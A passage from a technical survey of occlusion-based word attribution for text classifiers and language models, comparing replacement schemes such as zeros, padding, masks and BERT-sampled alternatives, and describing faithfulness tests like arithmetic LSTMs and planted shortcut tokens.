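The constant $b$ cancels, so it can't remove a reaction that adds the same amount to every occluded output. Fitting a separate correction for each share of missing words avoids this, because the intact text then has a different constant. Sridhar and colleagues also recommend separate corrections, but because the bias grows with the share of the input that is missing. This suggests that replacing one word at a time causes less bias than removing many at once.

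Even with separate corrections, the constants shift the scores of all the words in a text by the same amount. This can correct the signs in the "masterpiece" example, where all damage has the same effect, but it leaves the ranking unchanged, so words that score high only because the sentence doesn't make sense without them still rank high.

### Which model the scores explain

Both remedies are open to the objection that they explain a different model. Hase and colleagues raise it themselves when they defend the simple reply. They also raise it against an earlier proposal to evaluate explanations with a separate model trained for that purpose, since the results may not hold for the model in use.

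Whether the objection succeeds depends on which model people use. A company building a moderation system can include masked texts in the training data and deploy the resulting model. The explanations then concern the system that makes the decisions, though training on masked texts makes it slightly less accurate. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar require the deployed model and the measured model to be the same. But if an existing system has removed a blogger's post, an explanation of a retrained copy is of little use to the blogger, since the copy might have removed the post because of different words or not removed it at all.

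Retraining could well change which words matter. Training a model to classify reviews with half the words missing encourages it to use every available clue, whereas the original may have relied on one. Results from Hase and colleagues are consistent with this. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, they searched at random for the sets of words whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. The average fall was 55.78 percentage points with ordinary training and 31.62 with counterfactual training. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it too easy to drive a model's confidence up or down. But the retrained model may also have learned to manage without any particular word, in which case its lower scores accurately describe the retrained model but not the original.

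The same question applies to MCal in a milder form. Sridhar and colleagues say that MCal fundamentally alters the classifier, and they check that the altered version is still accurate. The original network, including its internal processing of the text, is unchanged. But the scores describe the corrected outputs, which someone using the uncorrected model never receives.

Plain occlusion has the advantage of describing the existing model, provided the researcher reports which replacement produced the scores. A score of 0.4 with a zero vector describes the model's response to that vector, and it is evidence about the word only to the extent that other reasonable replacements give similar scores.

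### Zeros and padding in current language models

Researchers still remove words in different ways. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces words of the question with padding tokens to test explanations of models that handle images and text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, zero the embeddings in Llama and Mistral models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that results depend on how tokens are removed and advises comparing methods only under identical changes to the text.

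Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) show in *Jacobian Scopes* how much the choice of replacement can matter. They ranked the tokens of a prompt with several gradient methods, replaced the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They ran this test on six language models, once with zero vectors and once with padding tokens. The table gives the combined result for passages whose last word the model has to predict, and a higher number means a larger fall. Fisher Scope is one of their own methods.

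| Model | Random tokens: zeros | Random tokens: padding | Fisher Scope: zeros | Fisher Scope: padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.26 | 0.41 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.35 | 0.51 | 1.77 | 2.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.67 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.52 |

In the LLaMA and Qwen models, padding tokens did somewhat more damage than zeros, and the new methods still outperformed the older ones. In the Gemma models, replacing the most influential tokens with padding had less than half the effect of zeroing them. On a translation task with the larger Gemma model, the order of the methods reversed when padding replaced zeros. Temperature Scope, another of the new methods, ranked last of the five gradient methods with zeros (0.99) and first with padding (0.48).

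Liu and colleagues conclude that their methods keep their advantage when the replacement changes, since one of them was best or tied for best in every padding test. But the two replacements give very different estimates of how strongly a Gemma model depends on certain words, and the results don't show which is more accurate. The experiment tested rankings from gradient methods and didn't compute occlusion scores. Occlusion uses the same operation, though, so its scores for these models probably vary in a similar way.

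The padding token also differs between models. LLaMA has a token used only for padding, while Qwen uses the same token for padding and for the end of a text. Putting Qwen's token in the middle of a sentence could therefore signal that one document has ended and another has begun.

In a transformer, a zero vector also changes how much attention the model gives to all the other words. Huang and Chan separate this effect from that of the missing content by running each test twice. In the first version, the model recomputes its attention for the altered text. In the second, they keep the attention weights from the original run, so the change in prediction comes mainly from the missing content. The second version stays closer to the original computation, but it combines attention weights and contents that would never occur together in a normal run.

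*Noiser* (2025) adds small, bounded noise to the embeddings instead of removing words, so the inputs stay close to familiar ones. It scores words by how well the prediction withstands the noise, which doesn't measure the effect of removing them. A model may be insensitive to small changes in the embedding of "masterpiece" and still depend entirely on the word being there.

### A learned sign of absence

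Most current language models learn by predicting the next token, so their training includes no mask tokens. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that replacing a word is a valid test only if the model was trained with that replacement. Otherwise, they write, the change in output reflects extrapolation rather than the word's role. By this standard, zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks all fail in an ordinary language model.

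Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained their own model, Steerling-8B, to predict the original tokens after a random share of them, from none to all, had been replaced with a mask token. Its training therefore included masks in any number and at any position. They report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10 per cent of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The comparison covers the whole design, which also routes predictions through human-readable concepts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training with masks.

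Other researchers use mask tokens more freely. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies 50 open language models by masking every combination of words in a question and its answer options. The paper describes replacing words with a mask token as common practice. One question, about which animal doesn't lay eggs, has 13 words to mask, which gives 8,192 versions with half of those words masked on average. Qin and colleagues find that small changes in a prompt's wording alter many of the measured interactions between words, even when the model's answer stays the same. Some of that instability could come from how the models react to heavily masked text. Comparing them with a mask-trained model would help to settle this.

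If a model is available only through an online service, users can change only the text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar point out that users can tell the model in the prompt that the text may contain redacted passages, and mark the missing words accordingly. This requires no special training, but the model must be able to follow the instruction.

Even models that have learned the mask well, such as Steerling-8B and RoBERTa, treat it as a hidden word rather than a missing one, and they can often predict which word it hides. If "masterpiece" is masked in "a flawless, unforgettable masterpiece", the rest of the phrase makes some word of praise likely, and the prediction may hardly change. The score then measures how much the actual word adds to what the model could infer from its surroundings, whereas deletion tests how the model classifies the text without the word.

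## Replacing the word with likely alternatives

A researcher can replace a word with several others that could plausibly have appeared in its place, run the classifier on each version and average the outputs. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko did this for tabular data in 2008, giving common values more weight. In a sentence, however, a word that is common overall may make no sense in a particular position. In 2020, two groups therefore used BERT to weight each replacement by how likely it is given the rest of the text. Harbecke and Alt call their method OLM, for occlusion and language modelling, and Kim and colleagues call theirs input marginalization.

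Both methods start by hiding the $t$-th word behind a mask token. Write $q_t(w)$ for the probability that BERT then gives to word $w$, and $x_{[t=w]}$ for the text with $w$ in that position. The average output for class $c$ is

$$\bar{P}_c = \sum_w q_t(w)\, P_c(x_{[t=w]})$$

OLM subtracts this average from the original probability, while input marginalization compares the two as log-odds:

$$R_t^{\text{OLM}} = P_c(x) - \bar{P}_c, \qquad R_t^{\text{IM}} = \log_2\frac{P_c(x)}{1-P_c(x)} - \log_2\frac{\bar{P}_c}{1-\bar{P}_c}$$

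Suppose a classifier gives "It's a masterpiece." a 0.98 probability of being positive. For the last word, BERT might assign a probability of 0.5 to "classic", 0.4 to "failure" and 0.1 to "masterpiece". If the classifier's outputs for the resulting sentences are 0.96, 0.03 and 0.98, their weighted average is 0.59, so "masterpiece" gets an OLM score of 0.98 − 0.59 = 0.39. The score for "a" is close to 0 because nearly all its likely replacements leave a grammatical, positive sentence. Using likely replacements avoids measuring the classifier's reaction to broken sentences.

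### Sampling, cutoffs and cost

Harbecke and Alt sample 100 replacements for each word from BERT's probabilities, so unlike plain occlusion, OLM can give slightly different scores each time. The standard error of a score is at most 0.05, because outputs between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, and averaging 100 samples divides that by 10.

Kim and colleagues instead use every token to which BERT gives a probability above 0.00001, and divide by the total probability of those tokens. The threshold keeps an average of 791 of the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary. The table shows the effect for a sentence of 20 tokens, and its last column gives the correlation with scores computed from the whole vocabulary.

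| Method | Replacements per token | Classifier runs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing or deletion | 1 | 21 | – |
| OLM | 100 draws | Up to 2,001 | – |
| Input marginalization, cutoff 0.001 | 33 | 661 | 0.9928 |
| Input marginalization, cutoff 0.00001 | 791 | 15,821 | 0.9999 |
| Input marginalization, whole vocabulary | 30,522 | 610,441 | 1 |

BERT also has to run once for each position. OLM often needs fewer classifier runs than the maximum because a replacement drawn several times needs only one run. A probability cutoff works better than a fixed number of candidates because some positions have many plausible replacements and others have almost none. Using the 100 most likely tokens gave a correlation of 0.9823, lower than the 0.001 cutoff achieved with a third as many tokens.

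Replacing two words together takes much more computation, because with 791 candidates for each word, a single pair has about 626,000 combinations. *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement* (2024), which uses input marginalization to train classifiers, avoids this by replacing all the chosen words with the most likely words according to BERT. It also notes that multiplying the probabilities of many replacements tends to give one version of the sentence nearly all the weight.

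### "Forced" and "glum"

Harbecke and Alt applied OLM to "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the negative review that RoBERTa classified correctly. Of the methods they compared, only the two based on resampling gave "forced" a high score. These are some of the words that BERT suggested in its place:

| Replacement | Times drawn out of 100 | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| familiar | 9 | 1.00 |
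| warm | 4 | 0.0007 |
| cold | 3 | 1.00 |
| ancient | 3 | 0.07 |
| beautiful | 2 | 0.0001 |
| bold | 2 | 0.63 |

Deleting "forced" has little effect, presumably because "thoroughly condescending" is enough for a negative label. But replacing "forced" with "warm" makes the prediction positive, even though "thoroughly condescending" is still there. Much of the score for "forced" therefore comes from the effect of positive words that could replace it. This effect is useful to know, but it is different from how much the negative label depended on "forced".

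A negative word can also receive a positive score if its likely replacements are more negative. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021) gives the example "good film, but very glum", which the classifier labelled positive with a probability of 98 per cent. "Glum" received a positive score. BERT suggested "bad" as a replacement in 26 of the 100 draws, and changing "very glum" to "very bad" would have reduced the probability to 0.3 per cent. Those draws alone contribute about 0.25 to the score.

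Harbecke and Alt also calculate the standard deviation of the outputs across the replacements, which they call OLM-S. It measures how sensitive the classifier is to the choice of word at that position, without using the original word. To see how much OLM differs from other methods, they correlate the methods' word scores within each sentence and average the correlations over three datasets. These are the two-label treebank, MNLI (judging how two sentences are related) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable).

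| Correlation with OLM | MNLI | Treebank | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| OLM-S | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

Deletion and the unknown-word token correlated more strongly with each other (0.73, 0.64 and 0.35) than either did with OLM. Resampling therefore gives different explanations, but low correlations can't show which explanations are better, and Harbecke and Alt don't treat the experiment as a test of quality.

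On the treebank, OLM was much closer to OLM-S, which ignores the original word, than to deletion. A simple case suggests why. If a share $a$ of the replacements reverses a confident prediction, the OLM score is about $a$ and the OLM-S score, a standard deviation, is about $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$, so both rise until $a = 0.5$. A high OLM score can therefore mean mainly that the position allows words that would change the label.

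Agreement on CoLA is also low partly because BERT tends to suggest words that make a sentence grammatical, so its replacements often repair an unacceptable sentence but rarely break an acceptable one. Replacing "confessed" with "was" in "The person confessed responsible" makes the sentence acceptable, so "confessed" scores high. In the acceptable sentence "This teacher is a genius", no word scores above 0.056. Among sentences that the classifier labelled correctly with at least 90 per cent confidence, word scores averaged 0.275 in unacceptable sentences and 0.038 in acceptable ones. Harbecke concludes that BERT's suggestions don't represent the data in this task, where many sentences are ungrammatical on purpose.

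### Results on treebank classifiers

Kim and colleagues tested input marginalization on a convolutional network, a bidirectional LSTM with attention, and BERT, all trained on the two-label treebank. They compared it with zeroing, which in their setup means replacing a word with the padding token.

The main test replaces a review's words in order of importance, up to 20 per cent of its tokens, and plots the probability of the predicted class as it falls. A smaller area under the curve is better because it means the top-ranked words mattered more. Over 700 sentences, the average area was 0.4972 for input marginalization, 0.5170 for the unknown-word token and 0.5284 for padding.

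But the test replaces words with BERT's suggestions, and so does input marginalization. A word whose BERT replacements lower the probability will score high and will also do well in the test. *Double Trouble* reproduced the result with a BERT classifier, then repeated the test with deletion. This reversed the order:

| Scores from | Area when BERT replaces words | Area when words are deleted |
|---|---|---|
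| Input marginalization | 0.4922 | 0.4732 |
| Padding token | 0.4970 | 0.4374 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.5047 | 0.4464 |
| Deletion | 0.5065 | 0.4241 |

Each test favours the scoring method that changes the text in the same way as the test does, so neither test can show which scores are better. *Double Trouble* also found no evidence that input marginalization beat deletion in four other tests.

In their second comparison, Kim and colleagues use the treebank's labels for single words. They argue that a faithful method should give neutral words low scores, and these words averaged 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with padding. This is evidence against padding if the classifier ignored those words. But a method that shrank every score would also give neutral words low scores, so the comparison also needs the average for sentiment words in the same sentences. Many neutral words, such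 as "to" and "of", are also easy to guess from context, and input marginalization gives such words low scores almost regardless of how the classifier uses them.

For 100 reviews, they also checked what share of the positive words were among the ten highest-scoring tokens. It was 72 per cent with input marginalization and 64 per cent with padding. Treebank sentences average about 20 words, so choosing ten at random would find roughly half of the positive words.

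The scores also depend on the language model. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, where "film" is only one of many things a sentence could be about. When Kim and colleagues trained it further on the treebank and left the classifier unchanged, the score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" in another fell from 0.631 to 0.321. They consider the new scores more reasonable because neither word expresses an opinion.

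### Predictable words

The replacements usually include the original word, because nothing prevents BERT from guessing it correctly. Let $p$ be the probability that BERT gives it, $y$ the classifier's original output, and $\bar{y}$ the weighted average output over all the other words. The average over all replacements is then $py + (1-p)\bar{y}$, and the OLM score is

$$R_t^{\text{OLM}} = y - \big[py + (1-p)\bar{y}\big] = (1-p)(y - \bar{y})$$

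The gap $y - \bar{y}$ measures how differently the classifier responds to the original word and to the others. The factor $1-p$ depends only on the language model. Suppose the original output is 0.95 and the average over the other words is 0.30:

| Probability of the original word | OLM score | Input marginalization score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.585 | 5.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 3.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 1.30 |
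| 0.98 | 0.013 | 0.35 |

The classifier behaves identically in all four rows, but the OLM score falls from 0.585 to 0.013. The log-odds scores shrink more slowly, but the last word would still rank far below the first.

*Double Trouble* found that BERT's first guess at a word was correct 49 per cent of the time in reviews, 60 per cent in sentence pairs and 65 per cent in reading passages of about 300 tokens. When the guess was correct, its average probability was between 0.81 and 0.86. Since $y - \bar{y}$ can't exceed 1, a word with $p = 0.81$ can't have an OLM score above 0.19. Words are easier to guess in longer texts, which probably helps explain why the average size of the scores in the reading passages was only 0.02 with input marginalization, compared with 0.09 with deletion.

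In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 because "air balloons" follows it. *Double Trouble* reports that the scores for "hot" and "air" stayed near zero each of the three times the researchers randomized the weights in the classifier's last layer. A score that barely changes when those weights are randomized reveals little about the classifier.

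Leaving the original word out of the average works when other words are reasonably likely. It amounts to dividing the OLM score by $1-p$, which gives 0.65 in every row of the table. But the next suggestion for "hot" is "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001, and giving such words all the weight brings back the unnatural text that the method was meant to avoid. OLM's sampling is also a practical problem, because when the original word has $p = 0.98$, only about two draws in 100 return a different word.

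*Double Trouble* suggests that input marginalization may work better for phrases than for single words. Each word of "hot air balloons" is easy to guess from the other two, but with all three hidden, the sentence could be about preparing almost anything for takeoff. However, replacing several words at once creates many more combinations of alternatives to consider.

### No word or another word

Harbecke defends low scores for predictable words, arguing that a word already implied by the context gives the classifier hardly any additional information. Critics reply that the classifier may depend on the word anyway. They are asking how the prediction would change if the word were absent, while Harbecke is asking how it would change if the writer had chosen another likely word.

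Deleting a word is usually better than replacing it with likely alternatives for finding faults in a classifier. For example, the newsgroup classifier may have learned to treat the surname Kolstad as a sign of electronics. If the sender's name also appears at the end of the post, a language model could easily restore it in the address, and the score would be close to zero. Deleting the name from the address would test that occurrence more directly, although the other copy could still hide the classifier's dependence on the name.

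Comparing a word with likely alternatives suits someone who wants to know whether different wording would have changed the result. A blogger rewriting a removed post has to replace the offending word, so the effect of ordinary alternatives is more useful than the effect of a gap. The comparison can also detect words that soften a judgement. In two negative reviews containing "bit" and "disappointing", Kim and colleagues found that "bit" counted against the negative label, because a likely alternative such as "very" would have made the criticism stronger. Replacing "bit" with padding didn't reveal this effect.

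Researchers who use Shapley values disagree in a similar way about how to fill in missing features. One option is to draw their values from the overall data, and the other is to draw them from cases that match the features still present. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the first option because the second can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use but that is correlated with one it does. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the second option for risk management, since the first tests models on combinations of features that never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right choice depends on the application.

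OLM uses the second option but avoids the fault that Janzing and colleagues describe, because it replaces only one word and keeps the rest of the text. If the classifier ignores which word is at a position, every replacement gives the same output and the score is exactly zero. Zeroing and deletion do not guarantee this, since the classifier may react to the gap. OLM's typical error is giving too little credit to a word that the classifier uses.

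Weighting replacements by their overall frequency in the training data is less attractive for text, since it ignores the rest of the sentence. Kim and colleagues tried it and judged the resulting explanations misleading, though they based this only on examples.

### Versions for large language models

Models that generate text can supply the replacements themselves. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* scores each token of a prompt by comparing the probability of the model's response with its average probability over all possible replacements for that token. The difficulty is that these models predict only the next token, while the likelihood of a replacement also depends on what follows it. Bayes' rule provides the missing step:

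$$q_t(w) \propto \Pr(w \mid \text{text before}) \times \Pr(\text{text after} \mid \text{text before}, w)$$

The score is the logarithm of the original probability of the response divided by the average:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\Pr(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_w q_t(w)\, \Pr(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with } w)}$$

Predictable tokens score low here too. The sum in the denominator includes the original token, so it is at least $p$ times the numerator, and $A_t$ can't exceed $\log(1/p)$. With natural logarithms, the highest possible score is 2.3 for a token with $p = 0.1$ and 0.11 for one with $p = 0.9$, however much the response depends on it. The paper's results fit this, since tokens with scores near zero were mostly ones that the context implied. The paper treats this pattern as informative and suggests that exceptions are a sign of a poorly trained model.

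Negative scores can help people improve prompts. One prompt began with "Passage:", followed by a text about the Cassini space probe and a question about its launch date. A small Llama model gave a muddled response. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score because the model preferred an ending that suggested "Sentence". When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the response began with "The answer is 1997".

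In most tests on six models and seven prompts, the method did better than occlusion and four other methods or came close to them. But it takes a lot of computation because it tries the entire vocabulary at every position. The researchers suggest trying only the most likely tokens, much as Kim and colleagues did.

Other methods use a separate language model to write the alternatives. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adapts LIME, which removes many random combinations of words and fits a linear model to the changes in output. In the adapted version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fills the gaps and leaves the other words unchanged. It writes 20 versions of each text, choosing words that should preserve the label in half of them and change it in the other half.

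The method was tested on BERT classifiers, using 150 texts in which people had marked the important words. Each figure is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would give 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammatical acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

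These results measure agreement with people, not faithfulness to the classifier. The design may also favour agreement, because Claude already associates certain words with sentiment and is instructed to change the label. Its replacements no longer follow the probabilities of ordinary text. The choice of language model also matters. With GPT-4.1 instead of Claude, the figure for film reviews fell to 0.578.

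Language models can also refuse to rewrite a text. Mihaila and colleagues compared their method with LLiMe, which uses a language model to paraphrase whole texts. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86 per cent of the hate speech examples, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

Natural replacements seem more useful when a method removes many words at once. *Double Trouble* found that deleting a single token lowered its classifiers' accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, while deleting about half the tokens, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26. Filling the gaps with BERT's suggestions improved LIME's results in a test that removed the top-ranked words and retrained the classifier, but it didn't bring LIME's scores closer to human judgements.

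*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) uses synonyms from an external language model instead of likely words. Its example code collects 40 responses to each version of a prompt and measures how much their meanings differ from those of the responses to the original prompt. This tests sensitivity to wording while keeping the meaning of the prompt roughly the same. If replacing "masterpiece" with "triumph" leads to the same responses, "masterpiece" gets a low score, even if the responses depend entirely on the praise.

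## Testing whether the scores find what the model uses

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a trained sentiment classifier, so Arras and colleagues began with adding and subtracting two numbers hidden in a sequence. These tasks are so simple that the correct scores are obvious.

Each step of a sequence is a pair of numbers. At the two relevant steps, the first slot holds a number and the second holds 0. At all other steps, the first slot holds 0 and the second holds a random number that the network should ignore. A subtraction problem might look like this:

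$$(0,\,0.7),\ (0.9,\,0),\ (0,\,0.6),\ (0.5,\,0),\ (0,\,0.8) \quad\rightarrow\quad 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$$

The correct scores here are 0.9 for the second step, −0.5 for the fourth and 0 for the others. For each task, Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs, each with one memory cell and 17 adjustable parameters, and kept only networks that solved the task almost perfectly. The training sequences had 4 to 10 steps, and the 2,500 test sequences had 13 or 14. Each network outputs a number instead of a class, so the occlusion score for a step is the fall in that number when (0, 0) replaces the step.

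They compared occlusion with gradient times input, contextual decomposition and layer-wise relevance propagation. Relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it. With $a_j$ for the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ for its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer, the rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k$$

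If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from its inputs, it passes back 4 and 2. Where an LSTM multiplies a signal by a gate, the version that worked best passes all the relevance back to the signal.

On addition, all four methods did almost perfectly. Their scores had correlations above 99.9 per cent with both numbers, and more than 99.6 per cent of the total score, ignoring signs, fell on the two relevant steps. Subtraction separated them:

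| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of score on the two relevant steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 100% | −100% | 100% |
| Relevance propagation | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9% | −50.0% | 49.4% |

Occlusion put 25.4 per cent of the score on the two relevant steps, a poor result given that spreading the score evenly over all the steps would put about 15 per cent there. The mean squared error between the sum of its two relevant scores and the network's output was 0.05, higher than the error of about 0.042 for scores that always added up to zero.

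### Why subtraction goes wrong

Arras and colleagues suggest that the networks respond unpredictably when a number is missing because they were always trained on inputs with two relevant numbers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the addition networks were trained that way too. A network that sums its inputs can treat (0, 0) as adding nothing, much like the linear classifier for which occlusion is exact. Subtraction also requires the network to track which number came first, which it does with its gates.

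The missing number also can't explain the scores at irrelevant steps, which make up three quarters of the total, because both relevant numbers are still present when occlusion zeroes an irrelevant step. However, the network never saw the pair (0, 0) in training, where every step had one slot with a value of at least 0.5. A network could learn to use the number in the second slot as a signal to ignore the step, and zeroing the step removes that signal.

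The two correlations give a further clue. One might guess that, without the first number, the network takes the second for the first and adds it. The scores would then be $n_a - 2n_b$ for the first number and $-n_b$ for the second, with correlations of 45 and −100 per cent. The actual results show the opposite pattern, with the trouble at the second number. A better fit is a network that gives some fixed output $k$ when the second number is missing. The second number's score is then

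$$R_b = (n_a - n_b) - k$$

which has a correlation of $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or −71 per cent, with $n_b$. This is only one possibility, because the 50 networks differed considerably. The standard deviation of this correlation was 19 percentage points.

Training new networks on sequences that include (0, 0) would test the explanation more directly. This is easy when (0, 0) replaces an irrelevant step, because the correct answer stays the same. But when it replaces one of the two relevant numbers, there is no correct answer to train on. If the remaining number is 0.5, the result could be 0.5 or −0.5, depending on which number is missing. The occlusion score for a relevant number therefore depends on the network's output for a problem that the task doesn't define.

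Arras and colleagues conclude that occlusion is unreliable. They regard the test as a minimum requirement, because a method that passes it may still fail on harder tasks. For example, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) reports that relevance propagation gave worse results on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM had more memory cells, perhaps because the gates then also stored the numbers.

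They also trained an LSTM to predict the final score in a simple game where coins count only after the player has collected a moneybag. Relevance propagation assigned the moneybag no relevance, because the network used it to open a gate and the propagation rule assigns no relevance to gates. Occlusion can detect inputs that act through gates, because it measures any change in the output, whichever part of the network causes it.

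### Removing words from reviews

Arras and colleagues used a deletion test on real text, with a bidirectional LSTM that sorted sentences into five classes. They took the 1,849 treebank test sentences with at least ten words and scored each word for the true class. They then removed one, two or three words per sentence and measured the change in accuracy.

In correctly classified sentences, they removed the highest-scoring words first, which should lower accuracy. In wrongly classified sentences, they removed the lowest-scoring words first, which should raise accuracy because those words counted against the right answer. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) had used the same design in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, zeroing up to 50 words in each newsgroup post.

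The results are on a scale where removing random words gives 0 and occlusion with the probability difference gives 100:

| Method | Correctly classified sentences | Wrongly classified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, probability difference | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, logit difference | 96 | 50 |
| Relevance propagation | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
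| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |

The squared gradient does worse than chance in the second column because it is never negative, so its lowest scores go to words that hardly affect the prediction rather than to words that count against the true class.

Occlusion's large lead in the second column comes from measuring the change in probability rather than the change in the logit. Suppose a review is positive, but the classifier's logits are 1.0 for "positive" and 1.5 for "negative". Removing word A raises the positive logit to 1.2, while removing word B lowers the negative logit to 0.5. Subtracting the new positive logit from the original gives −0.2 for A and 0 for B, so the test removes A first and the label stays wrong. The probability of "positive" rises from 38 to 43 per cent without A, but to 62 per cent without B, so a test based on probability removes B first and corrects the label.

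Relevance propagation and contextual decomposition also explain the logit, so the fair comparison is with the logit version of occlusion. Relevance propagation matches it in both columns and needs only one forward and one backward pass, while occlusion needs a separate run for every word.

### A test that repeats the method

Occlusion has an advantage in this test because its score also comes from removing a word. If the test removes one word and uses the same replacement as the score, no other ranking can produce a larger fall in the true class's probability. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they set occlusion at 100. A high result is therefore weak evidence for occlusion, but better evidence for relevance propagation, which never removes a word.

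Occlusion's advantage is less certain when the test removes several words. In the earlier example "moving, funny and never dull", "never" and "dull" score highest, but removing both lowers the log-odds by only 0.8. Removing the lower-scoring "moving" and "funny" would lower them by 3.0, so a different ranking can produce a larger drop than the occlusion ranking after just two removals.

Arras and colleagues zeroed words to calculate the scores but deleted them in the test, because deletion left more natural sentences. Zeroing words in the test gave similar results, so not every deletion test is sensitive to what replaces the removed words.

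*Double Trouble* found much greater sensitivity with BERT. On the treebank, deletion's scores came first when the test deleted words and last when it used BERT's suggestions, while input marginalization's moved from last to first. On pairs of sentences, input marginalization again moved from last to first, but deletion dropped only to third. These are the areas under the probability curve for the sentence pairs, where lower is better:

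| Scores from | Test deletes words | Test uses BERT's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.2506 | 0.3328 |
| Padding token | 0.2798 | 0.3240 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.3742 | 0.3636 |
| Input marginalization | 0.3912 | 0.2816 |

The two findings are compatible because a zero vector and a gap both remove a word, whereas BERT replaces it with another. But the unknown-word token also removes the word, and its scores did much worse than those from padding in the deletion test. Agreement between two replacements in one model therefore doesn't guarantee agreement between other replacements or in other models.

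Madsen and colleagues separate two requirements for faithfulness. The model's training must include the changes used in the test (validity), and the scores must predict the effects of those changes to within a chosen tolerance (agreement).

Occlusion scores agree perfectly with the effect of zeroing one word at a time, because that effect is what they measure. But they lack validity in an ordinary LSTM, where zeroing a word creates an unfamiliar input. The scores can then be badly misleading, as the arithmetic networks show. A deletion test that zeroes words can't detect this problem because it uses the same unfamiliar inputs.

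### Planted shortcuts

A better test needs a correct answer that doesn't come from removing words. Poerner and colleagues get one from hybrid documents and agreement sentences, and Hao gets one from hand-built LSTMs. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues plant an artificial cue in ordinary training data so that they know what the classifier relies on.

Their motivating example is a film review in which four methods rank the word "eastwood" differently. The size of the gradient ranks it highest, gradient times input and LIME rank it lowest, and integrated gradients puts it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier relies on actors' names couldn't tell from these rankings whether it does.

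The cues are made-up tokens, written here as #0 and #1, that never occur in the original texts. Bastings and colleagues tested three kinds:

- **Single token:** #0 means the label is 0 and #1 means it is 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 determines the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

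They inserted the tokens into random texts, set the labels to match and added these examples to the training data, which grew by 20 per cent. They did this for the treebank, IMDb reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, and trained a bidirectional LSTM and BERT on each dataset.

Two checks show that the classifiers use the cue. On test texts that all contain a cue, the LSTMs were at least 99.8 per cent accurate and the BERT models at least 99.7 per cent. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50 per cent on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicts the label. A good attribution method should therefore rank the planted tokens highest. Bastings and colleagues measure the share of top places these tokens occupy and how far down the ranking the last of them appears.

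They found that some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even with simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked remarkably well for BERT. Details such as whether a method used logits or probabilities could change the results significantly. They tested gradient methods and LIME, but not occlusion.

Occlusion should be well suited to this test. When the cue is an ordered pair of tokens, zeroing either one leaves a single token that doesn't predict the label, so the classifier has to rely on the review. If the review supports the other label, the prediction changes sharply and both tokens score high. If it supports the same label, both may score close to zero, but they could still rank first because removing any other word leaves the cue intact.

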